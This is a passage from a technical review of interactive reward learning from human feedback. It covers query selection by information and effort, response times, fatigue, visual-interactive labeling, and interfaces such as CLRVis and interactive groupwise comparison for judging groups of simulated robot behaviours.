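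On average, INQUIRE learned better than methods that used only one type of question, and better than a fixed schedule of three demonstrations followed by comparisons. Its advantage was clearest when the robot had to ask every question from the same starting position, where a second demonstration would look much like the first. It also had the best average accuracy relative to the effort it required, though this measure used the same invented effort values that guided its choices. In these tests, a program that always gave the best available answer replaced the person. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that real people's mistakes may depend on the type of question. A clumsy demonstration is still roughly right, while a wrong yes-or-no answer means the opposite of what the person intended.

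Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, add the chance that the person won't answer at all. Their robot already knows its task but not which side effects to avoid, such as breaking a vase on the way. It groups similar situations together and asks more about the groups where earlier feedback showed that its predictions were wrong. It then chooses a format, such as approval, correction or ranking, with the highest score:

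$$\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\, C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f + \epsilon}}$$

For each format $f$, $\psi(f)$ is the probability that the person responds and $C(f)$ is the time or mental effort required. The second term favours formats that the robot has rarely received by round $t$, where $n_f$ counts how often it has received each one and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Anand and Saisubramanian call $V_f$ the information gain and say that the system maximises it, but the printed formula divides by it, so a higher value lowers the score. $V_f$ is calculated from the mismatch that remains between the feedback and the model's predictions after training, so dividing by it might make sense as a preference for formats that the model learns from well, though Anand and Saisubramanian don't describe it that way.

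The method limits total effort instead of the number of questions, and each round deducts the effort that the chosen format requires. In four simulated settings, it caused about as much damage as the best alternatives, or less. These included always choosing the format that takes the least effort and always choosing the one most likely to get an answer. Corrections worked well even with little feedback, but they require someone to supervise the robot constantly. The robot needed more feedback to learn the same thing from approvals. The best order of formats depended on the task. Asking for demonstrations before corrections worked better when the robot pushed a box, but asking for corrections first worked better when it had to avoid vases.

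A later version, *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), adds a pilot study with 12 people and a study in which 30 people taught a physical robot arm to move an object without hitting others. In the user studies, the system learned people's response probabilities and costs from earlier interactions rather than having an expert set them. The paper reports that choosing the format adaptively sped up learning. But both versions assume that answers are immediate and accurate, and that the probability of an answer stays the same throughout. The model therefore can't represent someone who willingly gives corrections for ten minutes and then would rather just press a button.

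### What answer times reveal

The time a person takes to answer is a cost, but it is also evidence about how strongly she prefers one option. People tend to choose quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the two are close. Psychologists often explain this with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person collects noisy evidence for each option until the balance reaches a threshold. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in total reward between clips $A$ and $B$, and $T_0$ the average decision time when they are equally good. The model gives the same choice probabilities as Bradley–Terry, and it also predicts the time:

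$$\text{average time} = T_0\,\frac{\tanh(\Delta/2)}{\Delta/2}$$

The table shows the probabilities and the times for $T_0 = 4$ seconds.

| Difference in reward | Picks the better clip | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.0 s |
| 1 | 73% | 3.7 s |
| 3 | 95% | 2.4 s |
| 6 | 99.8% | 1.3 s |

It is hard to tell a reward difference of 3 from one of 6 using choices alone, because nearly every answer is the same in both cases, but the average response times differ by almost half. If each choice of $A$ counts as +1 and each choice of $B$ as −1, the average choice divided by the average response time equals $\Delta / 2T_0$, so this ratio doubles when the difference in reward doubles.

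Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use this relationship in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* and find that answer times add the most information when preferences are strong. This could change which queries are worth asking. If the reward model can already predict that a person will choose a half-step over an immediate fall, the choice adds almost no information, but the answer time could show how much better the half-step is.

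Answer times are harder to use with videos. People may spend most of the answer time watching the clips, and may decide halfway through one. The system has to estimate the viewing time and subtract it, and any error in that estimate looks like a change in preference. Careful people also take longer over everything, so it makes sense to compare each answer time with the same person's other times. A long pause doesn't always mean two clips are close in value, since the person may have stopped to read a message.

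### Fatigue over a session

A tired person may answer more slowly, or she may click at random to finish sooner. Random clicking is worse for a system that uses answer times, because a quick guess looks like a strong preference.

The most direct evidence on fatigue comes from surveys in which people make a series of choices, for example between journeys with different prices and travel times. In 1994, Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly found that answers in one such survey became more random as it went on. In *Not Bored Yet* (2012), Stephane Hess, David Hensher and Daly studied more surveys, found no clear trend towards more random answers in any of them, and concluded that concerns about fatigue were possibly overstated. But these surveys were short, often with no more than about 20 choices, and nobody had to watch videos. They offer some reassurance about a session like the 30 comparisons in Bıyık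 and colleagues' user study, but much weaker evidence about a session with several hundred.

The random order of the questions in that user study stopped fatigue from favouring either selection rule, but it doesn't show how much fatigue there was. A system could measure fatigue by repeating a few early comparisons later in the session and checking how often the answers change, though an answer may also change because the person has changed her mind about what she wants.

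To include fatigue in the Bradley–Terry model, a system can multiply the difference in reward by a consistency value, $k$, that falls over time. Suppose the easy pair is the crawl against the half-step, and 90% of the time a rested person picks the clip that fits her values. If $k$ falls by half, this drops to 75%, and the information gain drops from 0.53 bits to 0.19. At 5 seconds per answer, the rate falls from 0.106 bits per second to 0.038, so a break could easily be more useful than another question. If the system doesn't detect the change, it will also give her answers too much weight.

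### Where the cost weights come from

Seconds are easy to measure, but they have to be converted into bits before the system can subtract them from the information gained. In *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025), one of the comparison methods weighs what a robot would learn from asking about a preference or requesting a demonstration against the effort of the request, and it needs a scaling factor to make the two comparable. This factor has no natural value, because it depends on how much the person minds being asked and how much one more bit of information would improve the robot's behaviour. The improvement may be very small if that bit concerns a parameter that doesn't affect what the robot does.

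Dividing by time avoids the conversion, so it is less affected by differences between people. If someone takes twice as long over every query, all the rates halve and the easy pair still comes first. Under subtraction, with the weight on time still at 0.05, that person's scores would be 0.03 for the easy pair, −0.60 for the hard pair and −0.40 for the ranking. The system would switch from the ranking to the easy pair and soon stop asking.

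People also differ in which tasks they find slow, and this affects both rules. Someone who ranks four clips in 14 seconds instead of 20 gives 0.114 bits per second, which is better than the easy pair. A system that uses the average person's times would keep showing her pairs. Anand and Saisubramanian expect a person's costs to carry over to similar tasks, which is plausible but isn't evidence that they carry over to other people. Bıyık and colleagues transferred their constant from one group of simulated people to another, but this is weak evidence on the question because both groups came from the same random process.

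An error in the weight given to human effort affects when the system stops asking more than which question it chooses. In the example, any weight from zero to 0.07 leads to the same first question. At 0.11 the system asks nothing, so it gets no answers that could show the weight was too high. If the weight is too low, the person can still leave. It is therefore safer to start with a low weight and let her end the session herself, while the system records how long she takes over each type of query and replaces the average times with her own.

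## What does a person lose by not seeing the whole pool?

Even a system that balances information against effort can leave the person not knowing what else is in the pool. Metz and colleagues consider this a general weakness of simple feedback interfaces, which lack "a way to get a good overview" of everything available for feedback. They point to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a 2019 paper by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, in which people read four continuations of a passage and picked the best. These readers couldn't tell what else the language model tended to write.

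Metz and colleagues base their argument on a survey of 141 papers. They didn't compare interfaces with and without an overview, and they call for more experiments with people.

### What she can't tell from two clips

Suppose the pool holds 200 clips of Walker, and the person has answered 20 queries, each with two new clips drawn at random. She has seen 40 clips, a fifth of the pool.

She doesn't know how good or bad the behaviour in the pool gets. The chance that her 40 clips include both the best and the worst is about 4%. In theory, not knowing the range doesn't affect a forced choice, which depends only on the two clips in front of her, but it can affect her answer when she has an "about equal" button. If Walker moves at 0.10 metres per second in one clip and 0.15 in the other, both look very slow, so she may call it a tie. If she knew that the fastest clip in the pool only reaches 0.20,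 she might well decide that 0.15 was clearly better.

Rare behaviours such as the crawl are easy to miss, and it is hard to tell when a behaviour is absent from the pool. Not seeing Walker take a proper step is weak evidence that the pool contains none. With two such clips in the pool, she would miss both 64% of the time, and even with ten, she would miss them all 10% of the time. If the pool does contain a step, she needs to find it and compare it with another clip. Otherwise, she may do better to demonstrate one or let the robot practise for longer.

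She also can't check her answers for repetition or consistency. Suppose she prefers a crawl to a stumble in query 3, then sees near-copies of both in query 150 and prefers the stumble. The two opposite answers pull the predicted difference in reward to zero. That is right if she finds the clips equally good, but if she has changed her mind, only the later answer should count. She is unlikely to remember query 3, so she can't correct it. Metz and colleagues show a prototype interface with a scrollable list of past behaviours, which lets the user go back and see what effect her feedback had. But if she can look up her first answer, repeating a question no longer tests her consistency.

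Finally, she cannot choose which clips she judges. She may notice that Walker drags its left foot in one clip and want to compare it with a clip in which both feet leave the ground, but a standard interface shows her the next pair, which could be two clips of Walker falling.

The system also loses information, because what a person chooses to comment on is evidence of what she cares about. Metz and colleagues distinguish feedback that a system requests from feedback that people volunteer. When feedback is voluntary, silence can mean the person had no objection, and an occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down probably reflects a strong opinion. But the system no longer knows how the judged items were sampled, so a reward model that predicts 90% of her answers on pairs she picked herself may do much worse on the rest of the pool.

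### Visual-Interactive Labeling

When Metz and colleagues ask for candidates that suit the user as well as the model, they are drawing on Visual-Interactive Labeling (VIAL), a process for attaching labels to data, such as marking which photographs contain a person. It combines *active learning*, in which the system chooses the items to ask about, with visualisation tools that let users look through the data and choose for themselves. Bernard, Zeppelzauer and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Process for Visual-Interactive Labeling*, first described it, and they expanded it in *VIAL*. The process has six steps:

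1. **Preprocessing and feature extraction.** The system cleans the data and describes each item with a list of numbers, called features.
2. **Learning model.** It trains a model on the labels so far. Training has to be fast, ideally immediate, because the person is waiting.
3. **Result visualisation.** The person sees the data and the model's predictions, for example as a scatterplot in which similar items are close together.
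4. **Candidate suggestion.** The system proposes items that should improve the model.
5. **Labelling interface.** The person looks at an item closely and labels it.
6. **Feedback interpretation.** The system turns her input into training data. This is simple for a yes-or-no label. If she drags several items around a screen, the system has to decide whether to learn from their positions, the distances between them, or which items are now neighbours.

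The new label then goes back to the learning model, and the loop continues.

Metz and colleagues list only the last five steps when they apply VIAL to reward learning. The first step, which they leave out, may be the hardest for behaviours, because someone has to define what makes two clips similar before a system can arrange them. If the features are joint angles and body height, Walker's crawl may be grouped with the falls, since the robot is on the floor in both. Adding distance travelled should separate the crawl from the falls.

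In the fourth step, the system can choose candidates by the model's uncertainty, by disagreement among several models, by how much a label would change the model, or by the structure of the data alone. The person can also find candidates herself in the visualisation from the third step. Bernard and colleagues suggest two ways to combine the system's selection with the person's. The visualisation can mark the system's suggestions and leave the choice to her, or she can use it to check and steer the system's selection rule. They knew of tools that offered both kinds of selection, but none that merged them into a single strategy.

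One of their examples is a tool by Höferlin and colleagues that finds people in surveillance video. The user draws boxes around some people and some other things, and the system trains a classifier on them. She can then pick images from scatterplots of the classifier's predictions or ask for the ones it is least certain about. The tool groups similar images so that she can label them together. After a few rounds, the classifier performed about as well as one trained by uncertainty-based active learning alone, but needed far fewer examples.

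Another tool learns which footballers a user considers similar. It suggests players who differ most from those she has already judged, and she rates the similarity of two players with a slider. She can also search for a player by name. If she changes her mind, she can return to an earlier pair and change the score, which most pairwise interfaces for reward learning don't allow. To test the model, she can look up Lionel Messi and see which players the model scores as most similar to him. But even this tool doesn't show her how all the players relate to each other.

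These examples show that the process is workable, but not how much each step contributes. Bernard and colleagues leave measuring VIAL's success to future work.

### People against selection rules

*Comparing Visual-Interactive Labeling with Active Learning*, by Bernard, Hutter and colleagues, gives better evidence on whether people choose good candidates when they can see the data. In the study, people chose which points to label in a scatterplot. Plotting data with many features this way requires *dimensionality reduction*, which reduces the features to two coordinates while keeping similar items close together as far as possible. The researchers tried four ways of adding information to the plot. The most useful were colouring the points by class and drawing a convex hull, the tightest outline without dents, around each class. With this help, people could match or beat active learning.

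This only worked when the scatterplot separated the classes well. If two classes overlap on the screen, the user can't see the boundary between them, even if the original features distinguish them easily. *Active, but Visual, Learning*, a blog post about the study, mentions two reasons for people's advantage. People can label several points at once, and active learning tends to start badly.

That bad start is known as the *cold-start problem*. A rule that selects items with uncertain predictions needs a model that has already learned something. With no labels, the model's uncertainty contains almost no information about which items would be useful, and until the system has seen an example of every class, it may not search for the missing classes. Ensemble disagreement has the same weakness. After three answers, reward models may disagree mostly because they started from different random settings.

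The researchers identified ten strategies by watching people label data in three tasks and interviewing them afterwards. The first six in the table use the arrangement or content of the data, and the last four use the classifier's predictions.

| Strategy | What people choose to label |
|---|---|
| Equal Spread | Items far from everything labelled so far |
| Dense Areas First | Items in crowded regions |
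| Centroids First | Items at the centres of clusters |
| Cluster Borders First | Items at the edges of clusters |
| Outliers First | Isolated items |
| Ideal Labels First | Items that look typical of a class |
| Class Borders Refinement | Items where predicted classes mix |
| Class Outlier Labeling | Items far from the centre of their predicted class |
| Class Distribution Minimization | Items that may shrink the area a class covers |
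| Class Intersection Minimization | Items that may reduce the overlap between classes |

Bernard, Zeppelzauer and colleagues (2018), in *Towards User-Centered Active Learning Algorithms*, then turned each strategy into a program. Six of the ten share a rule that spreads the labels out. For each unlabelled item $x$, the program finds the distance $d$ to the nearest labelled item $t$, then picks the item for which this distance is largest:

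$$\arg\max_{x}\,\min_{t}\, d(x, t)$$

Equal Spread uses only this rule. Dense Areas First averages it with a score that is higher the closer an item is to its neighbours. In Walker's first pool of 199 falls and one crawl, the spreading rule should pick the crawl early if the features distinguish it from the falls. The density score alone would leave it until the end.

The researchers compared the programs with seven active-learning rules, random selection, and a near-optimal strategy that looked up the true labels to find the most useful item each time. Three of the seven rules used the uncertainty of predictions, and four used the disagreement within a committee of models. Every strategy chose 50 items, and the researchers repeated each test 50 times. They used four data sets: handwritten digits, measurements of iris flowers, recordings of male and female voices, and credit-card transactions,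 some of them fraudulent.

On the digits, Centroids First, Dense Areas First and Ideal Labels First were far more accurate than active learning at the start. Their progress slowed after about 20 labels, and active learning overtook them after about 35. Ideal Labels First found all ten digits within 11 labels on average, while random selection would need about 29 if the digits were equally common. But Ideal Labels First received a typical example of each digit in advance, which explains some of its lead.

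The researchers then started every strategy with one labelled example of each digit. The same three still led until about the 35th label, so their advantage didn't come only from finding all the digits sooner. Most of the strategies that used the classifier's predictions did worse than random selection on the digits, although Bernard and colleagues report that such strategies generally improved in later phases.

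The strategies that had started well on the digits failed in the early phase on the fraud data. Only 492 of the 284,807 transactions were fraudulent, and Bernard and colleagues suspect that the strategies kept choosing ordinary ones. Random selection would probably miss the frauds too, since 50 transactions drawn from the full set have only about an 8% chance of including one. Strategies that used the classifier's predictions were more competitive on this data.

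Walker's first pool looks more like the fraud data than the digits. Labelling typical items first would mean judging one fall after another, while picking whatever looks odd would turn up the crawl much sooner. Yet in most of the tests, Outliers First did worse than random selection at the start. A strategy that works well for learning to recognise digits may therefore be poor at finding the first useful behaviour, and vice versa.

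The simulation also weakens one argument for an overview. If choosing from dense clusters solves much of the cold-start problem, a system can do this without showing anyone the pool. The programs even had an advantage over people, because they used all the features instead of a two-dimensional scatterplot. Ideal Labels First is harder to automate, since someone has to know what a good example looks like. A person who can see the pool may add most here, because she can recognise a promising step before the reward model has learned to score such steps highly.

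### The case against an overview

Seeing the whole pool takes time. Watching 200 clips of 1.5 seconds each takes five minutes, enough time to answer about 75 queries at four seconds each, and a person would have to do this again for every new pool. Still images are quicker to scan, but a robot about to take a step can look just like one about to fall in a still. She also has to learn how to read the display.

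The display can also mislead her, because dimensionality reduction may lose patterns in the data and create others that aren't there. Two clips that appear close together on a map may be quite different, and a tight cluster may not correspond to any real kind of behaviour.

Even an accurate overview can steer people's judgements. In a project on patient well-being, Bernard and colleagues saw a physician pay too much attention to the features on the screen, and the resulting model reflected only those features. If an interface sorted Walker's clips by distance travelled, a person might start judging by distance because it was the easiest thing to see. Showing the model's predictions can cause similar problems. In the labelling experiment, people selected items quite differently when they could see the predictions. Seeing them seems to have helped people choose useful items, but it may also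 draw attention away from patterns in the data.

People also tend to choose what they notice or already know. A spectacular somersault may catch a person's attention even if the reward model can already predict that she will dislike it. If she only judges familiar kinds of behaviour, large parts of the pool may go unlabelled. As one remedy, Bernard and colleagues suggest showing her where the model is uncertain, so that she has a reason to look there but can still choose for herself.

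An overview does help people see their progress. Many participants in the labelling experiment asked when they would be finished, and a display of how much of the data's variety they had covered could have shown them.

### From labels to behaviours

Most of this evidence comes from classification, and some of it may not apply to behaviours. Researchers can measure accuracy directly on handwritten digits because each digit has a correct label that anyone can check, but a preference between two gaits has no such answer. Getting started is also different, because a classifier needs at least one example of every class, whereas a reward model needs to learn which behaviours are better than others, and nobody has a list of the kinds of behaviour it should be trained on.

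Another difference is that people and programs in the experiments picked items to label, while a person teaching Walker has to pick pairs to compare. The most typical fall and the most typical crawl may each be a sensible choice, but together they could make an obvious comparison that adds very little. The simulation also assumed that every label was correct, so it couldn't show whether people choose items they find easier to judge, which would be an important benefit for comparisons.

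People can take in a digit at a glance, but a behaviour unfolds over time. Metz and colleagues point out that clips can differ widely in length and content, and that there are few good ways to show many sequences of states and actions together. CLRVis and interactive groupwise comparison are two interfaces built to do this, so they provide more direct evidence than the labelling experiments.

The biggest difference is probably that the answers change the pool. A poor choice of digits wastes some labels, but the remaining digits are still there. If nobody notices the only crawl in Walker's first pool, the second may not contain one. An early overview is therefore more valuable than one would expect from the digit experiments, but any bias it introduces is also more harmful, because the robot will then practise whatever stood out to the person.

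## How can hundreds of behaviours be shown and judged in groups?

To show a whole pool on one screen, an interface needs a measure of how much any two behaviours differ. It can then put similar behaviours close together, so that a person can watch a few clips from a cluster and judge the whole cluster at once.

### Measuring how alike two clips are

Comparing clips frame by frame works badly because the clips differ in length and timing. Suppose Walker's body height is 1.2, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2 metres in a four-frame clip, and 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2 metres in a three-frame clip. The robot falls in the same way in both, but one frame later in the first. A frame-by-frame comparison gives a total difference of 1.0 metre over the first three frames and leaves the fourth with nothing to compare it to.

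*Dynamic time warping* gets round this by letting one frame match several frames of the other clip, as long as the order stays the same. Let $d(a_i, b_j)$ be the difference between the robot's state in frame $i$ of one clip and in frame $j$ of the other. The lowest total cost of matching the clips up to those two frames is

$$D(i,j) = d(a_i, b_j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

The system fills in a table of these values, starting from the first frames, and the last entry is the distance between the clips. In the example, the first two frames of the longer clip both match the first frame of the shorter one. The other frames match exactly, so the distance is zero.

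That is the right answer if timing doesn't matter, but someone who cares about speed would want a brisk step and the same step at half speed to be far apart. The two contain nearly the same poses, so their distance will be small unless the state also includes speed or position. The method also has to match the first frame of one clip with the first frame of the other, and the last with the last, so two clips of the same steady walk can seem different if one starts with the left foot forward and the other with the right. If a state lists joint angles in radians and distance travelled in centimetres, the distance travelled will outweigh the angles unless someone rescales the numbers.

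### Maps and trees

A pool of 200 clips has 19,900 of these distances. Kompatscher and colleagues tried three ways to turn them into something a person can use.

*PCA* (principal component analysis) finds the directions in which the data vary most and plots each behaviour's position along the first two. But the largest variation isn't always the most important. If Walker's 199 falls differ mainly in how the legs swing, both axes may describe leg swing, and the crawl could be plotted among the falls.

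*t-SNE* (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) tries to keep neighbours together. It turns the distance $d_{ij}$ between behaviours $i$ and $j$ into a probability that they are neighbours:

$$p_{j \mid i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2}}$$

It then moves points around the screen until their positions give similar probabilities. The value $\sigma_i$ sets the width of the neighbourhood around behaviour $i$, and the method adjusts this width so that every behaviour has roughly the same number of neighbours, often about 30. If the pool contains only one crawl, the method has to widen the crawl's neighbourhood until it includes about 30 falls, so the crawl may appear at the edge of the falls instead of far away from them. The size of a cluster and the gap between two clusters also mean little, and a second run from different starting positions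 can produce a different map.

*Agglomerative hierarchical clustering* builds a tree. Every behaviour starts as its own group, and the system repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left. A person can then select a small branch of almost identical falls or a large branch that contains most of them. If the crawl is far from every fall, it joins the tree late and has its own branch near the top, where it is easy to find. But the method produces groups even when behaviours vary smoothly, and it never undoes a merge. The tree can also depend on how the designer defines the distance between two groups, for example as the distance between their closest members or the average over all pairs.

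Kompatscher and colleagues compared the three methods over ten runs of a simulated task by measuring how much the true reward varied within each group. It varied significantly less within the tree's groups than within those a clustering program found on either map. The test didn't include people drawing their own groups on a map. Kompatscher and colleagues say that both maps grouped similar behaviours reasonably well, and that t-SNE seemed to do this better than PCA. They favour the tree partly because it provides ready-made groups, while finding groups on a map takes time and can introduce mistakes.

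### Ranking groups of single images

An early system of this kind, CLRVis, uses a t-SNE map. Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, avoided the problem of unequal lengths by asking people to judge single states, each shown as a still image. One round works as follows:

1. The robot follows its current policy for a while, then switches to random actions at a random moment. The system collects 2,000 states from these recordings.
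2. A neural network gives each image a position in an abstract space, with similar-looking images close together. From the second round on, the system adds the reward model's own internal description of each state, so that states with similar predicted rewards also move closer together.
3. t-SNE turns these positions into a map. The person moves the mouse over a point to see its image.
4. She draws outlines around clusters of states that seem about equally good, and types in their order from worst to best.
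5. The system turns the ranking into pairs. If one cluster ranks above another, every state in the first counts as better than every state in the second.

With $M$ clusters of $S$ states each, one ranking produces

$$\frac{M(M-1)}{2}\,S^2$$

pairs. Five clusters of 20 states give 4,000. Zhang and colleagues don't expect a time saving on that scale, since many of the pairs are similar and add little. They also tried asking for an average reward for each cluster, which people found difficult, and for comparisons of two clusters at a time, which worked less well than rankings.

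They compared CLRVis with a version of Christiano and colleagues' method in which people judge two single states at a time. The table shows how much human time each method needed to reach the pairwise method's best result. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the time per pair at which CLRVis would no longer save time.

| Task | Separate pairs | CLRVis | Saving | Break-even time per pair |
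|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm reaches a dot | 3,345 s | 1,330 s | 2.5-fold | 1.2 s |
| Running robot stands upright | 12,489 s | 1,800 s | 7-fold | 0.4 s |

These savings depend on an assumed 3 seconds per pair. Zhang and colleagues took this from the lower end of the times in the 2017 experiments, which used videos. A pair of still images may well be quicker to judge. At 1.5 seconds per pair, the savings would fall to about 1.3-fold and 3.5-fold. The estimated time for a ranking comes from one person who timed themselves over a few rounds.

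Simulated people also gave most of the answers. The simulated person who answered separate pairs made no mistakes, which favoured the older method. The one who used CLRVis looked up the true reward to pick clusters evenly spaced from bad to good, which a real user can't do. Zhang and colleagues tested CLRVis with a real person on the arm task and on a third task, in which a swimming robot curls into a horseshoe. The results were similar to the simulated person's or better, with three training runs each. They didn't test a real person on the task with the seven-fold saving because it would have taken too much human time.

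Using the reward model to arrange the map can make states easier to group, but it can also hide the model's mistakes. In the arm task, states with similar true rewards moved closer together as training went on. But if the model wrongly gives a crawl and a fall the same reward, the map will tend to put them together. A person who outlines both as one cluster without checking would leave the mistake in place, because CLRVis makes no pairs within a cluster.

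Single images also limit what people can teach. One frame can show whether a robot is upright, but Zhang and colleagues say a backflip would need sequences of images.

### Searching for reward weights on a map

*Interactive Reward Tuning* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) maps whole behaviours using dynamic time warping and t-SNE. Someone first defines several reward terms, and the user then looks for the right weight for each one. The system also needs a policy that can already act well for any set of weights.

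The user drags the mouse over part of the map to select some behaviours. The system plays sample videos and shows which weights produced them, along with charts of how each joint angle and position changed over time. A shaded band on each chart shows the range across all the selected behaviours. If the band is narrow, the behaviours are similar and one video probably represents them all, while a wide band is a reason to look further.

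Shi and colleagues demonstrate this by teaching Walker to do the splits. The four reward terms are the angle between the thighs, closeness to the ground, straight legs and a straight torso. The map shows two clusters. In the larger one, where straight legs and a straight torso have the highest weights, the robot keeps its body straight and falls over. In the other, it attempts the splits but sometimes tips over or bends its legs. The user can rule out these mistakes without watching every clip by filtering out behaviours in which the torso ends up near the ground or the knee angles are far from zero. She then chooses among the few that remain.

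This example shows how an overview could save time, but Shi and colleagues evaluated the interface with simulated users instead of people, and without robots. A program scattered 200 points at random over a square and chose one as the user's hidden ideal. The simulated user repeatedly picked the better of two clusters, then the better of the two smaller clusters within it, until one point was left. The score was 1 minus the distance between the final choice and the ideal.

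After 15 queries on average, this method scored 0.954 with one model of human error and 0.972 with another, while pairwise comparison scored 0.929 and 0.904. The simulation assumes that the map is accurate and that the user can judge a cluster's average value, the two things most in doubt with real behaviours. Shi and colleagues also warn that people new to visual analysis need training, which might take longer than the ordinary comparisons the method replaces.

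### A tree of robot movements

Kompatscher and colleagues' interactive groupwise comparison combines an overview of moving behaviours with a reward model learned from scratch. Each clip lasts one second (30 frames). The screen shows the pool of clips on the left and the two groups being compared on the right.

The pool appears as a hierarchical tree drawn as concentric rings. Each segment of the innermost ring is one behaviour, and segments further out are increasingly large groups. Kompatscher and colleagues chose this layout because it uses space well, leaves every group clickable and keeps the middle free for lines between behaviours. Clicking an outer segment adds all the behaviours under it to the comparison. The person can then remove any that don't belong, or move them to the other group, before choosing the better group.

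The lines in the middle show past and suggested comparisons. Coloured lines connect behaviours she has already compared, with one colour at the preferred end and another at the rejected end. This helps her remember her choices and avoid repeating a question. Grey lines connect behaviours on which the reward models disagree, as suggestions for the next comparison. The interface hides the predicted rewards so that they don't influence her choice.

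To suggest whole groups, the system trains three reward models and gives each pair of groups a score, which Kompatscher and colleagues define as

$$s(g_1, g_2) = \frac{v_{\text{between}}}{r\, v_{\text{within}} + \epsilon}, \qquad r = \frac{\text{size of the larger group}}{\text{size of the smaller group}}$$

Here $v_{\text{between}}$ is the average disagreement among the models over pairs with one behaviour from each group, and $v_{\text{within}}$ is the average over pairs from the same group. As before, $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. Suppose one group has 8 behaviours and the other 5, so $r$ is 1.6. If the disagreement is 0.06 between the groups and 0.02 within them, the score is about 1.9. With groups of equal size, it would be 3. With groups of 8 and 5 but the same disagreement within the groups as between them, it would be about 0.6.

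The score should favour groups that are each fairly uniform but hard for the models to rank. However, it measures disagreement between the models' predictions, and these can match even when a group is mixed. If all three models predict that a group contains one good crawl and seven bad falls, $v_{\text{within}}$ may be low even though no single judgement suits the whole group. The tree makes this less likely by grouping similar movements, and the person can still remove the crawl.

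### Eight pairs instead of forty

Suppose she prefers the group of 8 to the group of 5. CLRVis would pair every behaviour in one group with every behaviour in the other, which gives $8 \times 5 = 40$ preferences. Interactive groupwise comparison samples only 8 pairs, one for each member of the larger group. Every behaviour appears at least once, so some from the smaller group appear more than once.

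When Kompatscher and colleagues used all the pairs instead, the robot's policy often got stuck at a mediocre solution that small changes couldn't improve. They attribute this to *overfitting*, which here means the reward model fits the derived pairs too closely and learns a poor reward. They don't give figures for the difference.

Both methods produce the same share of mistakes. If one of the 8 behaviours is really worse than everything in the other group, 5 of the 40 pairs are wrong, and so is 1 of the 8 sampled pairs, which is 12.5% either way. The smaller number of preferences probably works better because using every pair gives large groups far too much weight. Suppose the person makes one broad comparison, in which 10 clips of Walker standing beat 40 clips of it lying down, and nine fine ones, in each of which one clip of it crawling beats one clip of it lying still. If every pair is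 used, the broad comparison produces 400 preferences and the fine ones produce 9, or about 2% of the total. With the sampling rule, the broad comparison produces only 40, and the share of the fine ones rises to 18%.

The fine comparisons matter because, as Kompatscher and colleagues point out, a robot that learns only that standing is better than lying on the ground will stand still to avoid falling. It also needs to learn that crawling forward is better than lying still. Zhang and colleagues found that CLRVis sometimes got stuck too, but they attributed this to a lack of variety in the states on the map and added random actions to fix it. Both explanations could be right, since more varied behaviour makes fine comparisons possible and the sampling rule keeps other comparisons from outweighing them.

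Another remedy is to keep every pair from a ranking but give them to the reward model together, as a single training example. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) reports that this reduced overfitting when OpenAI faced a similar problem with InstructGPT, a language model that learned from people's rankings of four to nine answers.

Any such conversion also assumes that people value similar-looking behaviours about equally. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) found that people's ratings of almost identical moments in three computer games could differ widely, and interprets this as inconsistency in human feedback. If that is right, collecting one judgement for a whole group might reduce some of the noise. But if people were reacting to small differences that matter, a single judgement would hide those differences.

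### Six simulated tasks

Kompatscher and colleagues tested their approach on six simulated tasks with three simulated users. The first compared single pairs of behaviours. The second compared groups of up to eight behaviours, always choosing the groups with the highest suggestion score. The third imitated a user who explores the pool and finds groups herself.

This third simulated person looked up the true average reward of each group and chose comparisons spread evenly from the worst behaviours to the best, without reading the chart or watching any clips. Kompatscher and colleagues justify this by saying that only a person who explores can perceive how good the behaviours are. That is a reasonable model of an ideal user, but it can't show whether people can find such groups with the interface.

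The table gives the average true reward of the final policies over five training runs per task. Higher is better, including for Reacher, where all the rewards are negative.

| Task | Single pairs | Groups, no exploration | Groups, with exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 1,221 | 1,754 | 2,053 |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 579 | 1,372 | 1,269 |
| Walker | 92 | 118 | 603 |
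| Reacher (a robot arm) | −280 | −239 | −202 |
| MountainCar | 18,059 | 18,363 | 18,259 |
| GridWorld | 762 | 712 | 770 |

Groups with exploration beat single pairs on all six tasks, but only slightly on MountainCar and GridWorld. Results for the harder robots varied greatly. For Walker, the standard deviation of 642 was larger than the average reward of 603.

To combine tasks with such different scales, the researchers rescaled the rewards so that the middle half of the results ran from 0 to 1. The next table shows the combined advantage over single pairs, then the rescaled reward from a second experiment in which every method used the same number of preferences.

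| Method | Preferences in the main test | Advantage over single pairs | Reward with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pairs | 400 | – | 0.582 |
| Groups, no exploration | 1,209 | 41.3% | −0.003 |
| Groups, with exploration | 690 | 69.34% | 0.920 |

The 69.34% gain is statistically significant ($p = 0.009$), but the 41.3% gain is not. The difference between the two groupwise methods isn't significant either ($p = 0.26$), so the main test doesn't show that exploration adds anything to comparing groups. The reported gap between those two methods, 28.04%, is exactly 69.34 minus 41.3, which suggests that all three percentages are differences on the rescaled axis. If so, 69.34% means a reward 0.69 units higher on that axis, not 1.69 times as high.

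In the second experiment, with equal numbers of preferences, groups without exploration did significantly worse than single pairs, as one would expect, because the information in derived pairs overlaps. Groups with exploration did significantly better than groups without it, but their lead over single pairs fell just short of significance ($p = 0.08$). So it can matter a great deal which groups a person compares, at least when she chooses them with perfect knowledge of their value.

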